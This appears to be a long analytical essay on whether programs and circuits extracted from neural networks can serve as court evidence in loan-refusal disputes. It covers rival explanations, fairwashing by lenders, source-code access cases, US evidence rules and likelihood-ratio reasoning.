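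A test that finds no difference is convincing only if it would have detected one that existed. To check this, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules: copying from the text after one cue and answering from memory after another. In six of these networks, they confirmed by removing components that the rules relied on different parts, and the tests detected the difference. The tests could still have missed very small effects in the Pythia models, or a difference at particular positions in the text.

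Mahale replies that the GPT-2 circuits were not interchangeable. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60.3% of examples about whether the answer came out right, but they would have agreed almost as often by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Mahale's agreement score was 0.015, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The circuits' successes and mistakes were therefore almost unrelated.

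This reply only partly succeeds. About a third of the circuits had just ten connections, and circuits of the least accurate size chose the right name only 51% of the time. Such circuits hardly do the task, so it isn't surprising that they disagree. The most accurate circuits were right 95% of the time and agreed on 92% of examples. Two circuits with that accuracy would agree on 90.5% even if their mistakes were unrelated, so a low kappa does not show that they reach their right answers in different ways. It could mean that each search cut different minor connections.

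The choice of method may matter as well. Mahale used a family of methods that estimate the importance of each connection separately. Makou and colleagues tried one of these methods on their larger models and found that its circuits kept only 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, compared with 79% to 99% for the method they preferred. The two studies could therefore both be right, since good circuits for one behaviour may share a mechanism even if a range of published settings also produces many poor circuits. The poor circuits would still be a problem for an authority that receives a single circuit from a company, because it can't tell a good circuit from a poor one without further tests.

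Makou and colleagues' approach suggests a test for a lender's network. If an expert finds one circuit using applications from students and another using applications from pensioners, each circuit should also be run on the other group's applications before anyone claims that the network treats the two groups differently. The expert must cut every connection outside the circuit being tested. A common shortcut is to keep all the outgoing connections of each component in the circuit, but this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

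### Whether programs vary as much as circuits

Programs may vary less than circuits, because one line of code can represent many redundant connections. If units A and B both copy the move, a program needs only one variable for it. Huang and colleagues, who translate small transformers into D-RASP code and then shorten it, give the example of copying a list. A circuit would have to connect the answer to every position where the relevant item might be, while their program does this in a single operation.

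Interpreting a circuit can also create new rivals. In Méloux and colleagues' experiment, a single circuit had hundreds of readings as logic gates.

Huang and colleagues report that changing the random starting point for training, or the penalty on program length, can lead to a different program, but that the programs are often similar. This is encouraging, but it is only limited evidence against rival programs that pass the same tests. Networks trained from different starting points are different networks and may work in different ways, so only the comparison of penalties tests whether one network has several programs. Every program in that comparison is a shortened version of the same translation, so the search would be unlikely to find a rival built from different steps.

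Programs that solve the same task can differ in their steps. Huang and colleagues found two such programs for transformers trained to copy strings in which no pair of neighbouring tokens occurs twice. One records sequences of three tokens, and the other works only by selecting and combining information from earlier positions. In a dispute about whether a network records such sequences, an expert therefore could not use one network's program as evidence about another.

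### When two explanations are equivalent

An expert counting rival programs needs a rule for when two programs are the same. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. A version of R that adds the facts in a different order may therefore be equivalent to R at a suitable level of detail. R and S are not equivalent if the permitted alignment maps are strict enough, because a network can then follow R without following S.

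Nobody can check every possible network, so the paper offers an approximate test called congruity, which doesn't require knowing either program:

1. Alter parts of each network that don't affect its behaviour. The resulting variants should still follow the same program as the original.
2. Compare the networks' activations, treating them as similar if a linear map can turn one set into the other.
3. Check whether each network is closer to its own variants than to the other network. If it usually is, the score is near 0. If the variants and the other network are equally close, the score is near 1.

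The researchers first tried this on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs by hand, four that sort the list and two that count, and built 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same program scored high. Pairs with different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs of a sorting and a counting network averaged 0.01. All the networks were at least 96% accurate, so their outputs would hardly have distinguished them.

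The test also gave sensible results for trained language models. On the task with John and Mary, earlier studies had found that GPT-2 and Pythia models use different circuits. The average score between the two families was 0.13, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them.

An expert could in principle build some networks that follow R and others that follow S, and see which group the lender's network resembles. But to produce variants of the lender's network, the expert would have to know which parts don't affect its behaviour, and competing circuits differ on which parts those are. Equivalence can also be a matter of degree, as the score of 0.43 shows, and a court would still have to decide which differences matter to the case.

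### Searching for rivals and reporting what they share

*Dead Salmons* recommends that researchers who can't single out one explanation should report the whole set that fits. In a dispute, an expert can apply this advice as follows:

1. **Define a material difference.** Before the search, write down the legal question, the differences between programs that would change its answer, the tests and the pass marks.
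2. **Search in several ways.** Vary the settings that competent analysts disagree about, as Mahale did. Penalise new programs for reusing what earlier ones relied on, as Chen and colleagues did with connections. If the lender offers P, a search that penalises any use of the debt fact should find Q. Each side's theory of the case should also go on the list as a program, whether or not the software finds it.
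3. **Give every candidate the same tests.** Include cases on which other candidates do well, and keep a record of failed and discarded searches.
4. **Separate the survivors.** If two remaining programs answer the legal question differently, find an input or an intervention for which they predict different results, and try it on the network.
5. **Report what the survivors share.** State their common findings as the result, and list the points on which they still differ as unresolved.

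Suppose the second lender's disputed applicant owns a home, has recently moved and has a foreign bank account. R, S and T all give the right output for every combination of the three facts, so an expert who can only run the network can't rule out any of these programs. The expert can still report that the network refuses anyone with at least two of the facts, and that it would have accepted this applicant without the move or without the foreign account, but can't say whether the network guesses ethnic origin.

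If the expert also has the weights and has found activations that hold a count and a guess, two swaps can distinguish the programs. The base case is a homeowner who has recently moved and has no foreign account. A program predicts no effect if the expert changes something it doesn't use.

| Change to the base case | Network | R | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | accept | accept | accept | accept |
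| Count set to 2 | refuse | refuse | accept | refuse |
| Guess set to "yes" | refuse | accept | refuse | refuse |

Only T remains, so the expert can now report that the network contains both steps and that either is enough for a refusal. The swaps still have to pass the checks for misleading alignment maps and unused pathways. The report should also state how many searches were run and how varied they were, because another expert may find a program that nobody has tried yet.

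## When a party to the dispute supplies the program

A search done honestly can leave several programs that pass the same tests, and a lender that runs the search itself can choose which one to disclose. In the example of ten extractions from the first lender's network, eight produced Q ("refuse if moved") and two produced P ("refuse if debt"). Debt is the more respectable reason, so the lender could disclose P without mentioning the eight extractions that produced Q.

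The lender can also influence the result before it has any programs to choose from, by picking a method that never looks inside the network or leaving out the test cases on which P fails. Competent analysts also make different choices in good faith, so an applicant who sees only the finished program can't tell whether the lender steered the result. The applicant's expert may not be neutral either. If both R, which counts facts, and S, which starts by guessing ethnic origin, pass a loose test on the second lender's network, that expert has a reason to report only S.

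### Explanations between opponents

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that explanations produced after a decision can't achieve the law's aims when the two sides' interests conflict. A developer debugging a model wants the most accurate explanation available. A bank that has refused a loan expects the applicant to use the explanation against it, so it prefers one that is hard to contest. According to Bordt and colleagues, the bank can influence the explanation through its choice of method, the method's settings, the exact boundary the model draws between acceptance and refusal, and sometimes the reference data the method compares the applicant with.

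In one study, four methods that score how much each fact contributed to a single decision gave markedly different scores for the same person and the same model. Another kind of method looks for changes to the facts that would have reversed the decision. On a standard set of German credit data, there were more than 100 such explanations for each person, and a bank could pick whichever suited it without saying anything false.

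Part of this argument applies to extracted programs too, because the lender still chooses the method, settings and test cases. The lender also chose the network. It could have trained several that make nearly the same decisions and used the one whose program looked best, although that program would still accurately describe the network that refused the applicant.

The argument is weaker where it depends on there being no true answer. Bordt and colleagues hold that a complicated model generally has no unique true reason for a decision, and that even experts examining it could not find one. They are right that there is no unique answer to how much each fact contributed, for example when a network refuses only people who have both debt and a recent move. But an expert can show that P is false without finding the one true program, because the network still refuses the applicant after the debt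 is deleted.

Bordt and colleagues also think that testing explanations is usually redundant, since an examiner could test the model's decisions directly. That is a good objection when the applicant only wants to know whether paying off a debt would have helped. It fails for R and S, because only tests of the network's internal steps can tell them apart.

### Fair-looking rules for an unfair model

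One form of this problem is fairwashing, which means promoting the false impression that a model respects some ethical value. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues named it in *Fairwashing* (2019), where they used models trained on real data to show that software can find short rule lists that agree closely with an unfair model but are considerably less unfair. Some of the same researchers returned to the subject in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021). Bordt and colleagues cite several other demonstrations that people can manipulate explanation methods.

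P could mislead a regulator in the earlier example, where 50 of the lender's 1,000 past applicants belong to an ethnic minority, including 15 of the 20 who had moved and had no debt. Suppose also that 10 of the 50 had moved and had debt.

| Past applicants | Network refused | P would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Minority (50) | 25 (50%) | 10 (20%) |
| Everyone else (950) | 175 (18%) | 170 (18%) |

Program P makes the lender look almost even-handed, although the network refused minority applicants at nearly three times the rate of other applicants. A regulator can find the actual disparity by calculating refusal rates from the network's decisions instead of the program's.

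That precaution doesn't help if the lender supplies R when the network follows S, because both programs produce the same refusal rates. Someone outside the lender needs access to the network to expose the substitution.

### Access to evidence in 168 disputes

In Stewart's study of 168 disputes, challengers with some access to evidence won far more often than those with none, but the study's method limits what it can show. Stewart searched two legal databases for cases from 2012 to 2025, reviewed about 800 results, and added cases from regulators' enforcement actions, academic surveys, investigative journalism and advocacy groups. Each case had to involve a formal challenge to a harmful decision in which an algorithm played a material part.

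Stewart counted access as full if the challengers obtained the system's inputs, its outputs, and either its logic or comparable cases. Access was partial if they had only outputs or could infer patterns from aggregate data. A win could be a judgment, an injunction, a regulator's formal finding or a settlement of at least $50,000. Two weeks later, Stewart reclassified 50 of the cases and gave 47 the same level of access. Stewart therefore applied the rules fairly consistently, but a second person might have applied them differently.

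The quality of the company's explanation made no visible difference. Among challengers with access, 34 of 36 won after a detailed explanation and 33 of 35 won after none. All four challengers who had a detailed explanation but no access lost. Four cases are too few to prove much, but they are consistent with the worry that an applicant can't do much with a program they can't test.

Stewart does not claim that access caused the wins. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, judges may order disclosure more readily when a claim looks strong, and companies often settle when disclosure would embarrass them. Government agencies had access in every resolved case they brought, but they had more money and expertise than most challengers. Borderline cases also counted as partial access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims about the system, so a case could count as having access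 partly because the challengers had prepared it well.

The exact percentages may also not be reliable, because the study's main table has 28 cases without access, while its full list of cases labels 38 that way. Going by the list, 1 of 14 resolved cases without access succeeded, compared with 1 of 11 in the table. The difference between cases with and without access remains under either count, but it is only an association.

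### What source-code inspections revealed

Courts have dealt with a similar problem with software that produces criminal evidence. Twenty people charged with drunk driving in New Jersey challenged the Alcotest, a breath-testing device made by Draeger. Draeger at first refused to disclose the device's source code, so the early hearings relied on tests with samples of known alcohol content.

In *State v. Chun* (2007), the Supreme Court of New Jersey allowed the defendants to have the code analysed at their own expense. They could propose an independent software house, and if Draeger objected and the parties couldn't agree on another, the retired judge hearing the evidence would choose one. The order specified two software versions, required a method the parties had already agreed on, and set a 90-day deadline for the report.

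The Supreme Court of New Jersey's final judgment, *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008), describes what emerged:

- When someone gave a third breath sample, the device had six readings to store but room for only four. It could overlook the lowest reading and report too high an alcohol level. Draeger's own expert identified this error.
- An adjustment for ageing fuel cells could raise one of the device's two types of reading by up to a quarter of the gap between them. Both independent reviewers missed it, and it came to light only when a Draeger programmer mentioned it near the end of his testimony.
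- Someone had switched off a function that shuts the device down after a catastrophic error.

The court accepted the adjustment as scientifically sound and found the device reliable, subject to conditions. It ordered the state to recalculate every pending result that was based on three samples. It also found that most of the thousands of errors the defence expert alleged were only matters of programming style. The inspection was worthwhile, but the independent reviewers would have missed the adjustment on their own, so an inspector should also be able to question the people who built the system.

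In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division considered TrueAllele, a program that linked a murder suspect to DNA on a gun and a ski mask. Its developer, Cybergenetics, had offered to let the defence expert inspect the code, but the expert could take only handwritten notes, under video surveillance, and would automatically owe $1 million for any breach of the terms. The expert replied that being unable to compile or run the code would hamper any rigorous inspection.

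The court ordered access to the source code and the records of testing, design, bugs and changes, under a protective order that lets the defence use the material for the case but not pass it on. Defendants must first show a particular need for the material, and the court held that Pickett had done so. It did not decide whether TrueAllele was reliable, and it identified no errors in the program. It did cite reviews of two similar programs, writing that one had shown New York City's program to be unreliable and the other had found coding errors in STRmix. The developer of STRmix (2021) responded that some statements about its software in briefs supporting Pickett were incorrect.

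Both rulings rested partly on the rights of people accused of crimes, so a refused borrower can't count on the same access. Even in criminal cases, the software's role can matter. In a 2025 brief, NJSACOP, an association of New Jersey police chiefs, opposes disclosing a facial-recognition system's code, arguing that the system played a minimal role and that prosecutors don't intend to present its results at trial. A lender could hardly make that argument about a network that decided the application.

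### Why source code is not enough for a network

Draeger's programmers wrote the fuel-cell adjustment into the source code, where a careful reader could have found it. The lender's source code contains no refusal rule, so an order covering only the code would leave out everything the network learned.

Mark Perlin, who created TrueAllele, estimated that reading the program's 170,000 lines of code at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years. The reader would at least have seen the program's rules by then, but someone who spent years reading a network's weights one by one might still not know what it had learned. An expert examining a network therefore needs the weights and everything else required to rerun the decision, as well as permission to change inputs and activations and save the results.

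Networks are also easier to change without changing the code. One of the organisations supporting Pickett pointed out that the version of TrueAllele used in his case was newer than every validation study the prosecution cited. A lender can replace the rule its network has learned just by retraining it, and the code stays the same.

### The developer's case for secrecy

Perlin told the court that at least ten other groups had developed similar software and that competitors could profit from his company's code. He argued that inspecting it was unnecessary because more than thirty validation studies and publications were available and anyone could test the program online. The court in the Alcotest case also saw considerable merit in the argument that how a device works hardly matters if it consistently measures known samples correctly.

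A lender has a similar commercial interest, perhaps a stronger one, because a thief who obtains the weights and the code can use the network immediately. The lender can also argue that applicants who know the exact rule will game it, for example by concealing a house move.

These are good reasons to limit who sees the network, but they don't justify letting only the lender check its own program. In Pickett's case, the state's Attorney General conceded that disclosure would not harm the prosecution. The court noted that Perlin had not mentioned his own involvement in the validation studies. Criminal Legal News' *New Jersey appellate court holds defendant entitled to source code* reports that the court also rejected earlier rulings that had accepted such studies in place of the code. For a lender, tests of known cases are even less adequate, since R and S would both pass them. European law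 also leaves it to a court or authority to weigh a trade secret, so claiming one does not settle the question of disclosure.

### Safeguards and what they cost

The first step is to make sure everyone is examining the network that made the decision. A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one weight produces a different hash. If the lender deposits the hash with a regulator when it starts using a network, an expert can later confirm that the file the lender hands over is the same one. The preprocessing code and threshold need hashes as well. The record of each decision also has to identify the version that made it, because otherwise the lender could hand over a genuine file that wasn't used for the refusal.

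Calculating a hash takes very little computation, but storing every old version with the software needed to run it is more expensive. Stewart proposes that if a company has not kept the version that made the decision, the law should presume in favour of the affected person. Without a penalty of this kind, losing the file could be the easiest way for a lender to defend itself.

An analysis plan filed in advance makes it harder for the lender to pick P from ten extractions. The plan should specify the method, settings, test range, permitted alignment maps and pass marks, and require the lender to report every run. Experts must spend time on it before anyone knows whether the method will work on the network. It must also allow changes that the expert reports and justifies. Its main weakness is that the lender, who may have had the network for years, could test plans privately and file one that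 produces P. An appointed expert should therefore choose the settings, or at least add some that the lender did not propose.

Once the lender has committed to a program, the other side should choose some of the test cases. The applicant's expert would try someone who has moved but has no debt, and P would fail at once. Stewart suggests a limit of 50 queries per decision, partly to stop people reconstructing the system. That limit may protect a network with hundreds of inputs, but four queries would reveal everything the first lender's network does. Stewart also warns that companies could make a system behave differently during tests, as in emissions fraud, so an independent person should run the queries on the copy with the matching hash. The applicant's expert may also pick unrepresentative cases, which is a reason to report them separately from a random sample.

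In an independent re-extraction, a second expert works from the same copy of the network without seeing the lender's program. This roughly doubles the cost of extraction. If the results differ, the court has a specific disagreement to test on the network, though the difference does not prove that the lender cheated. Agreement is reassuring only if the experts did not have the same blind spot, as the two reviewers of the Alcotest apparently did.

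Confidential inspection by a court-appointed expert is the best answer to the argument for secrecy. The expert receives the weights and can run any relevant test, but discloses only what the parties need for the dispute. The applicant must then trust someone else's examination, and the lender still bears some risk of a leak. Someone must also pay the expert, and the case may take much longer. In the Alcotest litigation, drunk-driving prosecutions were on hold from January 2006 to March 2008, though the source-code inspection accounted for only part of that time.

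Few refused applicants could justify this expense on their own. CK's phone contract, for example, would have cost €10 a month. But a lender usually applies the same version of a network to many people, so a regulator could commission one inspection and make the findings available in all their disputes. Each applicant would then need only a test of whether the findings hold for their own case.

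## Admitting and weighing the program as evidence

When an independent inspector gives the court a program and its test results, two decisions remain. In an American jury trial, the judge first decides whether the jury may hear the evidence (admissibility), and the jury then decides how much it proves (weight). A judge who sits alone can easily merge these decisions, but they are worth keeping apart because sound evidence can still prove very little about the disputed refusal. For example, the 98% agreement between P ("refuse if debt") and the first lender's network is accurate but doesn't show why the network refused this applicant.

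### Rule 702 and the Daubert factors

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert opinions in US federal courts. The party offering the opinion must show that, more likely than not, it will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Furman (2026) explains that many courts had been treating these requirements as matters of weight rather than admissibility. That practice led to a 2023 amendment that put the standard of proof into the rule's text.

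The last requirement is particularly hard to meet with extracted programs. The D-RASP method, for example, translates an altered copy of the network. Even if a judge accepts the method, its user still has to show that the altered copy and the lender's network treat this applicant the same way.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court listed five factors a judge may consider when deciding whether a method is reliable, none of which is decisive on its own.

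Extraction does best on the first factor, whether the method can be and has been tested, because experts can rerun the network with changed facts or swapped activations. The judge should also ask whether a false program could have passed the same tests.

The second factor is the known or potential error rate. Researchers can measure how often a program's answers differ from the network's. Huang and colleagues' final programs differed about 5% of the time on average. It is much harder to measure how often a method misdescribes a network's internal steps, because nobody has a correct description of a trained network's steps to compare against. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) recommends first trying methods on networks whose mechanisms are known. InterpBench provides 86 partly artificial transformers of this kind, and Tracr turns a written program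 into a transformer. An expert could run an extraction method on these networks and count its mistakes, but the resulting error rate might not hold for a lender's network, which wasn't designed to follow a known program.

The third factor is whether standards control how experts use the method. Lan and colleagues write that the field has no widely enforced standards for auditing its experiments. In Mahale's experiment, 73.2% of pairs of analyses gave different statements about the same model, which suggests that much is left to the analyst without such standards.

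Peer review, the fourth factor, gives only limited assurance that a finding is correct. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about how networks learned the same behaviour. A third paper later found that both were partly right, and that they could not be compared because their methods differed. A judge who had seen only one of the first two papers would have had little reason to doubt it. Much of the work on language models that read weights is also too recent to have been independently reviewed.

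Acceptance by other researchers, the fifth factor, depends on the claim. Researchers widely agree that changing an activation provides better evidence of a cause than finding a correlation does. They disagree about which alignment maps to allow, and some doubt that fully reverse-engineering large networks is realistic.

A judge could admit part of an expert's evidence and exclude the rest. Results from rerunning the network with changed facts, and measurements of how often the program's output matches the network's, should usually be admissible if the expert used the version of the network that made the decision. Claims about the network's internal steps need more support, which an expert might be able to provide if the network is small and the experiments are well controlled. A claim that no other program fits the network would be hard to admit given current research.

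### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 covers the opinions of witnesses, so a party might try to avoid the rule by offering a computer's output without an expert. According to National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026), a party offering AI output in a civil case usually has to show only that it is relevant and authentic. Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. The version published for comment in August 2025 applied Rule 702's requirements to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, if the same statement from a witness would count as expert opinion.

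The rule is not in force and may never be. On 7 May 2026, the federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules decided not to recommend it for the time being. Furman, the committee's chair, reports that it revised the draft and planned to present it to technology experts in the autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated at the time that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The experts met the committee in Boston on 15 October, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are slowly moving towards shelving the project.

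Whether such a rule would cover an extracted program depends on its wording:

| Wording | Program written by a language model | Program from conventional extraction software |
|---|---|---|
| "Machine-generated evidence" (August 2025) | Covered | Covered |
| "Computer-generated conclusions" (suggested by law professor Andrea Roth) | Probably covered | Probably covered |
| "Product of artificial intelligence" (May 2026 redraft) | Almost certainly covered | Unclear |

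The first wording literally covers any computer printout, as the legal advocacy group WLF (2026) objected. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports Roth's alternative, which fits extracted programs well because a party who offers such a program is offering a conclusion about the network. The redraft defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. A language model fits this definition, but software that translates weights into code by fixed steps may not. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that the Boston panelists struggled to draw this line between AI-generated conclusions and ordinary uses of software.

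Who or what wrote an extracted program is a poor basis for deciding how to treat it as evidence. The program P misdescribes the lender's network whether a language model, conventional software or a person wrote it.

The redraft would also have limited effect, because it applies only if no expert presents the program. If an expert testifies that Q ("refuse if moved") describes the network, Rule 702 applies however the expert obtained Q. If a loan officer instead hands the court a printout of P, the redraft would ordinarily require the lender to call an expert. Other proof, such as convincing validation tests, could be enough only in exceptional circumstances.

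Parts of the redraft's note for judges would be awkward for programs written by language models. Under the note, judges should consider whether the output can be reproduced, but a second run of a language model may produce different code. If nobody can explain how an AI process reached its result, the court should usually find that its reliability has not been established. Nobody can fully explain how GPT-6 Astra got from the weights of the Breakout network to a Python program. But the note allows validation studies with a low error rate to overcome this problem, and experts can test a program against the network without knowing how the language model produced it. A party with such a program should therefore rely on those tests rather than on the language model's general reputation.

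The note also raises the concern that nobody can cross-examine an AI system, and it suggests warning juries that the system's output may be wrong. This concern is weaker for an extracted program, because the other side can run it on any applicant. Running it doesn't show how many other programs the lender discarded, so someone who took part in the extraction should still testify.

National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports fears that requiring an expert would favour parties with more money. In a loan dispute, that could easily hurt the applicant, who may have used a language model because they couldn't afford an expert.

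### Working computers and free assessment

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Prosecutors once had to prove that the computer was working properly, but Parliament repealed the requirement in 1999. The presumption became notorious because of the Post Office's Horizon accounting system, which sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's records. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the presumption in criminal cases, so the law may have changed since.

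The presumption that a computer was working properly should do little for a lender that offers P. It may support the claim that the network produced the recorded score, but it doesn't show which rule the network learned. A computer can work perfectly while running a network that refuses everyone who has moved. The presumption also shouldn't count as support for P's reliability, because extraction software with no bugs can still produce P if the lender leaves out the applicants whose results contradict it.

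The Horizon cases also show that a presumption can be hard to rebut for the person it is used against. The accused needed evidence of faults in a system that other people controlled, and a refused applicant is in much the same position.

Courts in much of continental Europe follow the principle of free assessment. The law mostly does not fix how much each kind of evidence counts, so judges weigh all of it together and give reasons for their conclusion. *The Use of Data from Information Systems in Court Proceedings* (Bankova and Dimitrov, 2026) describes a Bulgarian case from 2025 in which a bank customer lost money to a phishing attack. The court combined log files, text messages, a technical expert's conclusions and witness testimony to reconstruct what the customer did and in what order. A court that treated P this way would compare it with the reruns, the lender's records and the loan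 officer's account, and would soon have reason to doubt it.

Under free assessment, courts can still refuse evidence. In an election dispute, Bulgaria's Constitutional Court accepted only officially submitted data that it could verify. According to Bankova and Dimitrov, it did not accept isolated fragments of voting machine memory without the matching official records. These are only two cases from one country, but a continental court could reasonably refuse a program in the same way if nobody can connect it to the version of the network that made the decision.

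### How far a test should change the court's mind

The likelihood ratio is a standard way to express the weight of evidence. For the first lender, it compares how probable a test result would be under each of two explanations:

likelihood ratio = (probability of the result if the move was the reason) / (probability of the result if the debt was the reason)

A ratio above 1 favours the move, a ratio below 1 favours the debt, and a ratio of exactly 1 favours neither. To update their view, the judge multiplies the odds they gave before the test by the ratio:

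odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

The lender's first piece of evidence is that P reproduces the disputed refusal. This applicant has both debt and a recent move, so the network should refuse them whether the reason was the debt or the move. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/1 = 1, and the match is no evidence of which of the two was the reason.

An expert then deletes the debt from the application and reruns the network, which still refuses. Suppose this test misleads 2% of the time, for instance because someone loaded the wrong copy of the network. The result then has a probability of 0.98 if the move was the reason and 0.02 if the debt was:

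likelihood ratio = 0.98 / 0.02 = 49

Suppose the judge had thought the debt four times as likely as the move, because debt is a common reason for refusing a loan. The odds for the move were then 1 to 4, and the rerun changes them to

1/4 × 49 = 12.25

or about 12 to 1 for the move. This corresponds to a probability of about 92%.

Both the 4 to 1 and the 2% are assumptions. Nobody has measured how often reruns of lenders' networks mislead, and the conclusion depends heavily on that figure:

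| How often the rerun misleads | Likelihood ratio | Odds after starting at 4 to 1 for the debt |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | About 12 to 1 for the move |
| 10% | 9 | About 2 to 1 for the move |
| 25% | 3 | 4 to 3 for the debt |

An expert can usually help the court more by reducing this figure than by arguing about the starting odds. For example, checking the cryptographic hash of the network file makes it much less likely that someone loaded the wrong copy.

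The ratios from two tests can be multiplied only if the tests' errors are independent. Running the same test twice doesn't produce a ratio of 49 × 49 = 2,401, because an expert who loaded the wrong copy the first time and did not notice will repeat the mistake in the second run.

The calculation also compares only two explanations. Like Q, a third program, "refuse if debt or moved", predicts that the network will still refuse after the expert deletes the debt, so the ratio between them is 1. To distinguish them, the expert has to keep the debt and delete the move. The network then accepts the applicant, as Q predicts and the other program does not.

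For the second lender, every output test gives a ratio of 1 between R, which counts facts, and S, which starts with a guess at ethnic origin. Swapping activations can give a higher ratio, but with a very flexible alignment map the ratio would still be close to 1.

Selective disclosure can also weaken the evidence. Suppose the lender ran ten extractions and was always going to disclose a program in which the debt determined the decision. The court has to ask how likely it was that at least one of the ten would produce such a program even if the debt played no part. If that was very likely, the lender's disclosure of P is almost no evidence that the debt played a part.

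Courts have good reasons to be wary of such figures. In *People v. Collins* (1968), the Supreme Court of California overturned a conviction after a prosecutor had multiplied probabilities that had no basis in evidence and treated them as independent. In *R v T* (2010), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales objected to an expert's use of likelihood ratios for a shoe print because the underlying data were too uncertain. A court could object to the 2% above for the same reason. Judges may also dislike the starting odds, which can introduce a general belief about why people are refused loans before anyone looks at this applicant's case.

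An expert can avoid some of this by leaving the starting odds to the court and describing the ratio in words: "We would expect this result if the move was the reason, and be surprised by it if the debt was." The calculation is still a useful check. If an expert can't explain why a result is less likely under the rival program, the result shouldn't count against that program.

### Grades for interpretability claims

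Lan and colleagues want auditors to be able to check claims about networks' internals systematically. They propose an online platform where researchers would post replications, failed experiments and criticisms of published work, and would gradually turn the lessons into shared guidelines. Auditing software would record which evidence each claim depends on. If someone later refuted a result, the software would mark every claim that relied on it as doubtful. This would help a court when flaws in an expert's method come to light only after the expert's report.

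The worked example is an imaginary study of a medical model that reads short descriptions of patients and flags possible heart attacks. The study claims that certain components do the reasoning. The auditors obtain the exact model, code and data, check how the researchers changed the descriptions, and repeat the main experiments with new examples. The study passes these checks, but the auditors find a problem with its measure of success, which was only the probability of the label "urgent".

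That probability can rise for irrelevant reasons. Suppose the model gives "urgent", "not urgent" and some third answer a probability of one third each. If an intervention rules out the third answer, the other two both rise to one half, and the model is no closer to choosing between them. When the auditors instead measure the difference between the scores for "urgent" and "not urgent", several of the components have little effect or the opposite effect. They reject the central claim even though they could reproduce the results. An expert who examines a lender's network should likewise measure whether the score crosses the threshold, because that decides the case.

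Lan and colleagues also sketch a scheme for grading claims that a circuit is minimal, meaning that it contains nothing unnecessary. Software would estimate a score between 0 and 1 from evidence such as how much performance drops when researchers remove each connection. Cut-offs from 0.95 down to 0.60 would then help turn the score into a grade from A to E.

A court should not take a top grade to mean that an explanation is probably true. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a tiny network with two redundant units. An explanation that lists only one of them would score well on minimality, and the correct explanation, which lists both, would score badly. The scheme could likewise reward an explanation that leaves out a network's redundant guess at someone's ethnic origin.

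Their other example, a ten-item scorecard, is closer to what a court needs. They used a language model to check a short explanation of how a model completes the sentences about John and Mary. The explanation passed eight items, including tests on new data and comparisons with a baseline. It failed two because it did not report whether the result held for different random starting points, or whether the search could have made different choices when two connections seemed equally important. Both gaps concern rival explanations, so a lawyer could turn them into questions for the expert. However, the language model judged only whether the written explanation mentioned the evidence, so an expert could pass by describing tests that were badly done.

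The scheme is only an illustration. Lan and colleagues say that an audit system shouldn't be trusted until people have tested and refined it in practice, and that a study can pass an audit and still be wrong. They compare their plan to GRADE, which rates the certainty of medical evidence. They answer the objection that the field is too young for standards by proposing minimal guidelines that anyone can challenge and revise. Constant revision causes problems in litigation, so the parties should agree on a dated version of the guidelines before the tests begin.

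### From test results to findings

A court can match each pattern of results to a particular finding. A single grade for the program would not show which claims it supports. The table assumes that the expert used the lender's original network and the applicant's original data.

| Test results | Finding they support | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The program does not reproduce the refusal | The program does not explain this decision | The actual reason |
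| The program reproduces the refusal, and nobody has tested anything else | None about the reason | Every program that also predicts a refusal |
| The network still refuses after the expert deletes the stated fact | The refusal did not depend on that fact alone | Whether the fact would have been enough without the others |
| The program matches the network on the disputed case and on all relevant changes to its facts | Which facts counted, and which changes would have reversed the refusal | The network's internal steps |
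| Activation swaps succeed, but they also succeed for absurd programs or untrained networks | Only what the output tests support | The network's internal steps |
| Swaps succeed with a map fixed in advance, the controls fail as they should, and the step is active in the disputed case | The network carried out this step when it refused the applicant | Whether the step changed the result, unless the expert tested that too |
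| Several programs pass every test and give the same answer to the legal question | The answer they share | Differences that don't matter to the case |
| Several programs pass every test and give different answers to the legal question | None on that question | The legal question itself, which the burden of proof may decide |
| Nobody can extract a program, but the expert can rerun the network | Whatever the reruns establish about this applicant | Any general rule |

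The fourth row would be enough for many refused applicants. To prove that the network inferred their ethnic origin, an applicant needs the sixth row, which experiments have so far come close to mainly in small networks with simple tasks.

### Who should bear the doubt when extraction fails

A failed extraction is weak evidence for either side, because the methods can fail on a network with a lawful rule. They may be about as likely to fail when the refusal was lawful as when it was unlawful. If the other evidence is no clearer, the result depends on who has the burden of proof, usually the person making the claim.

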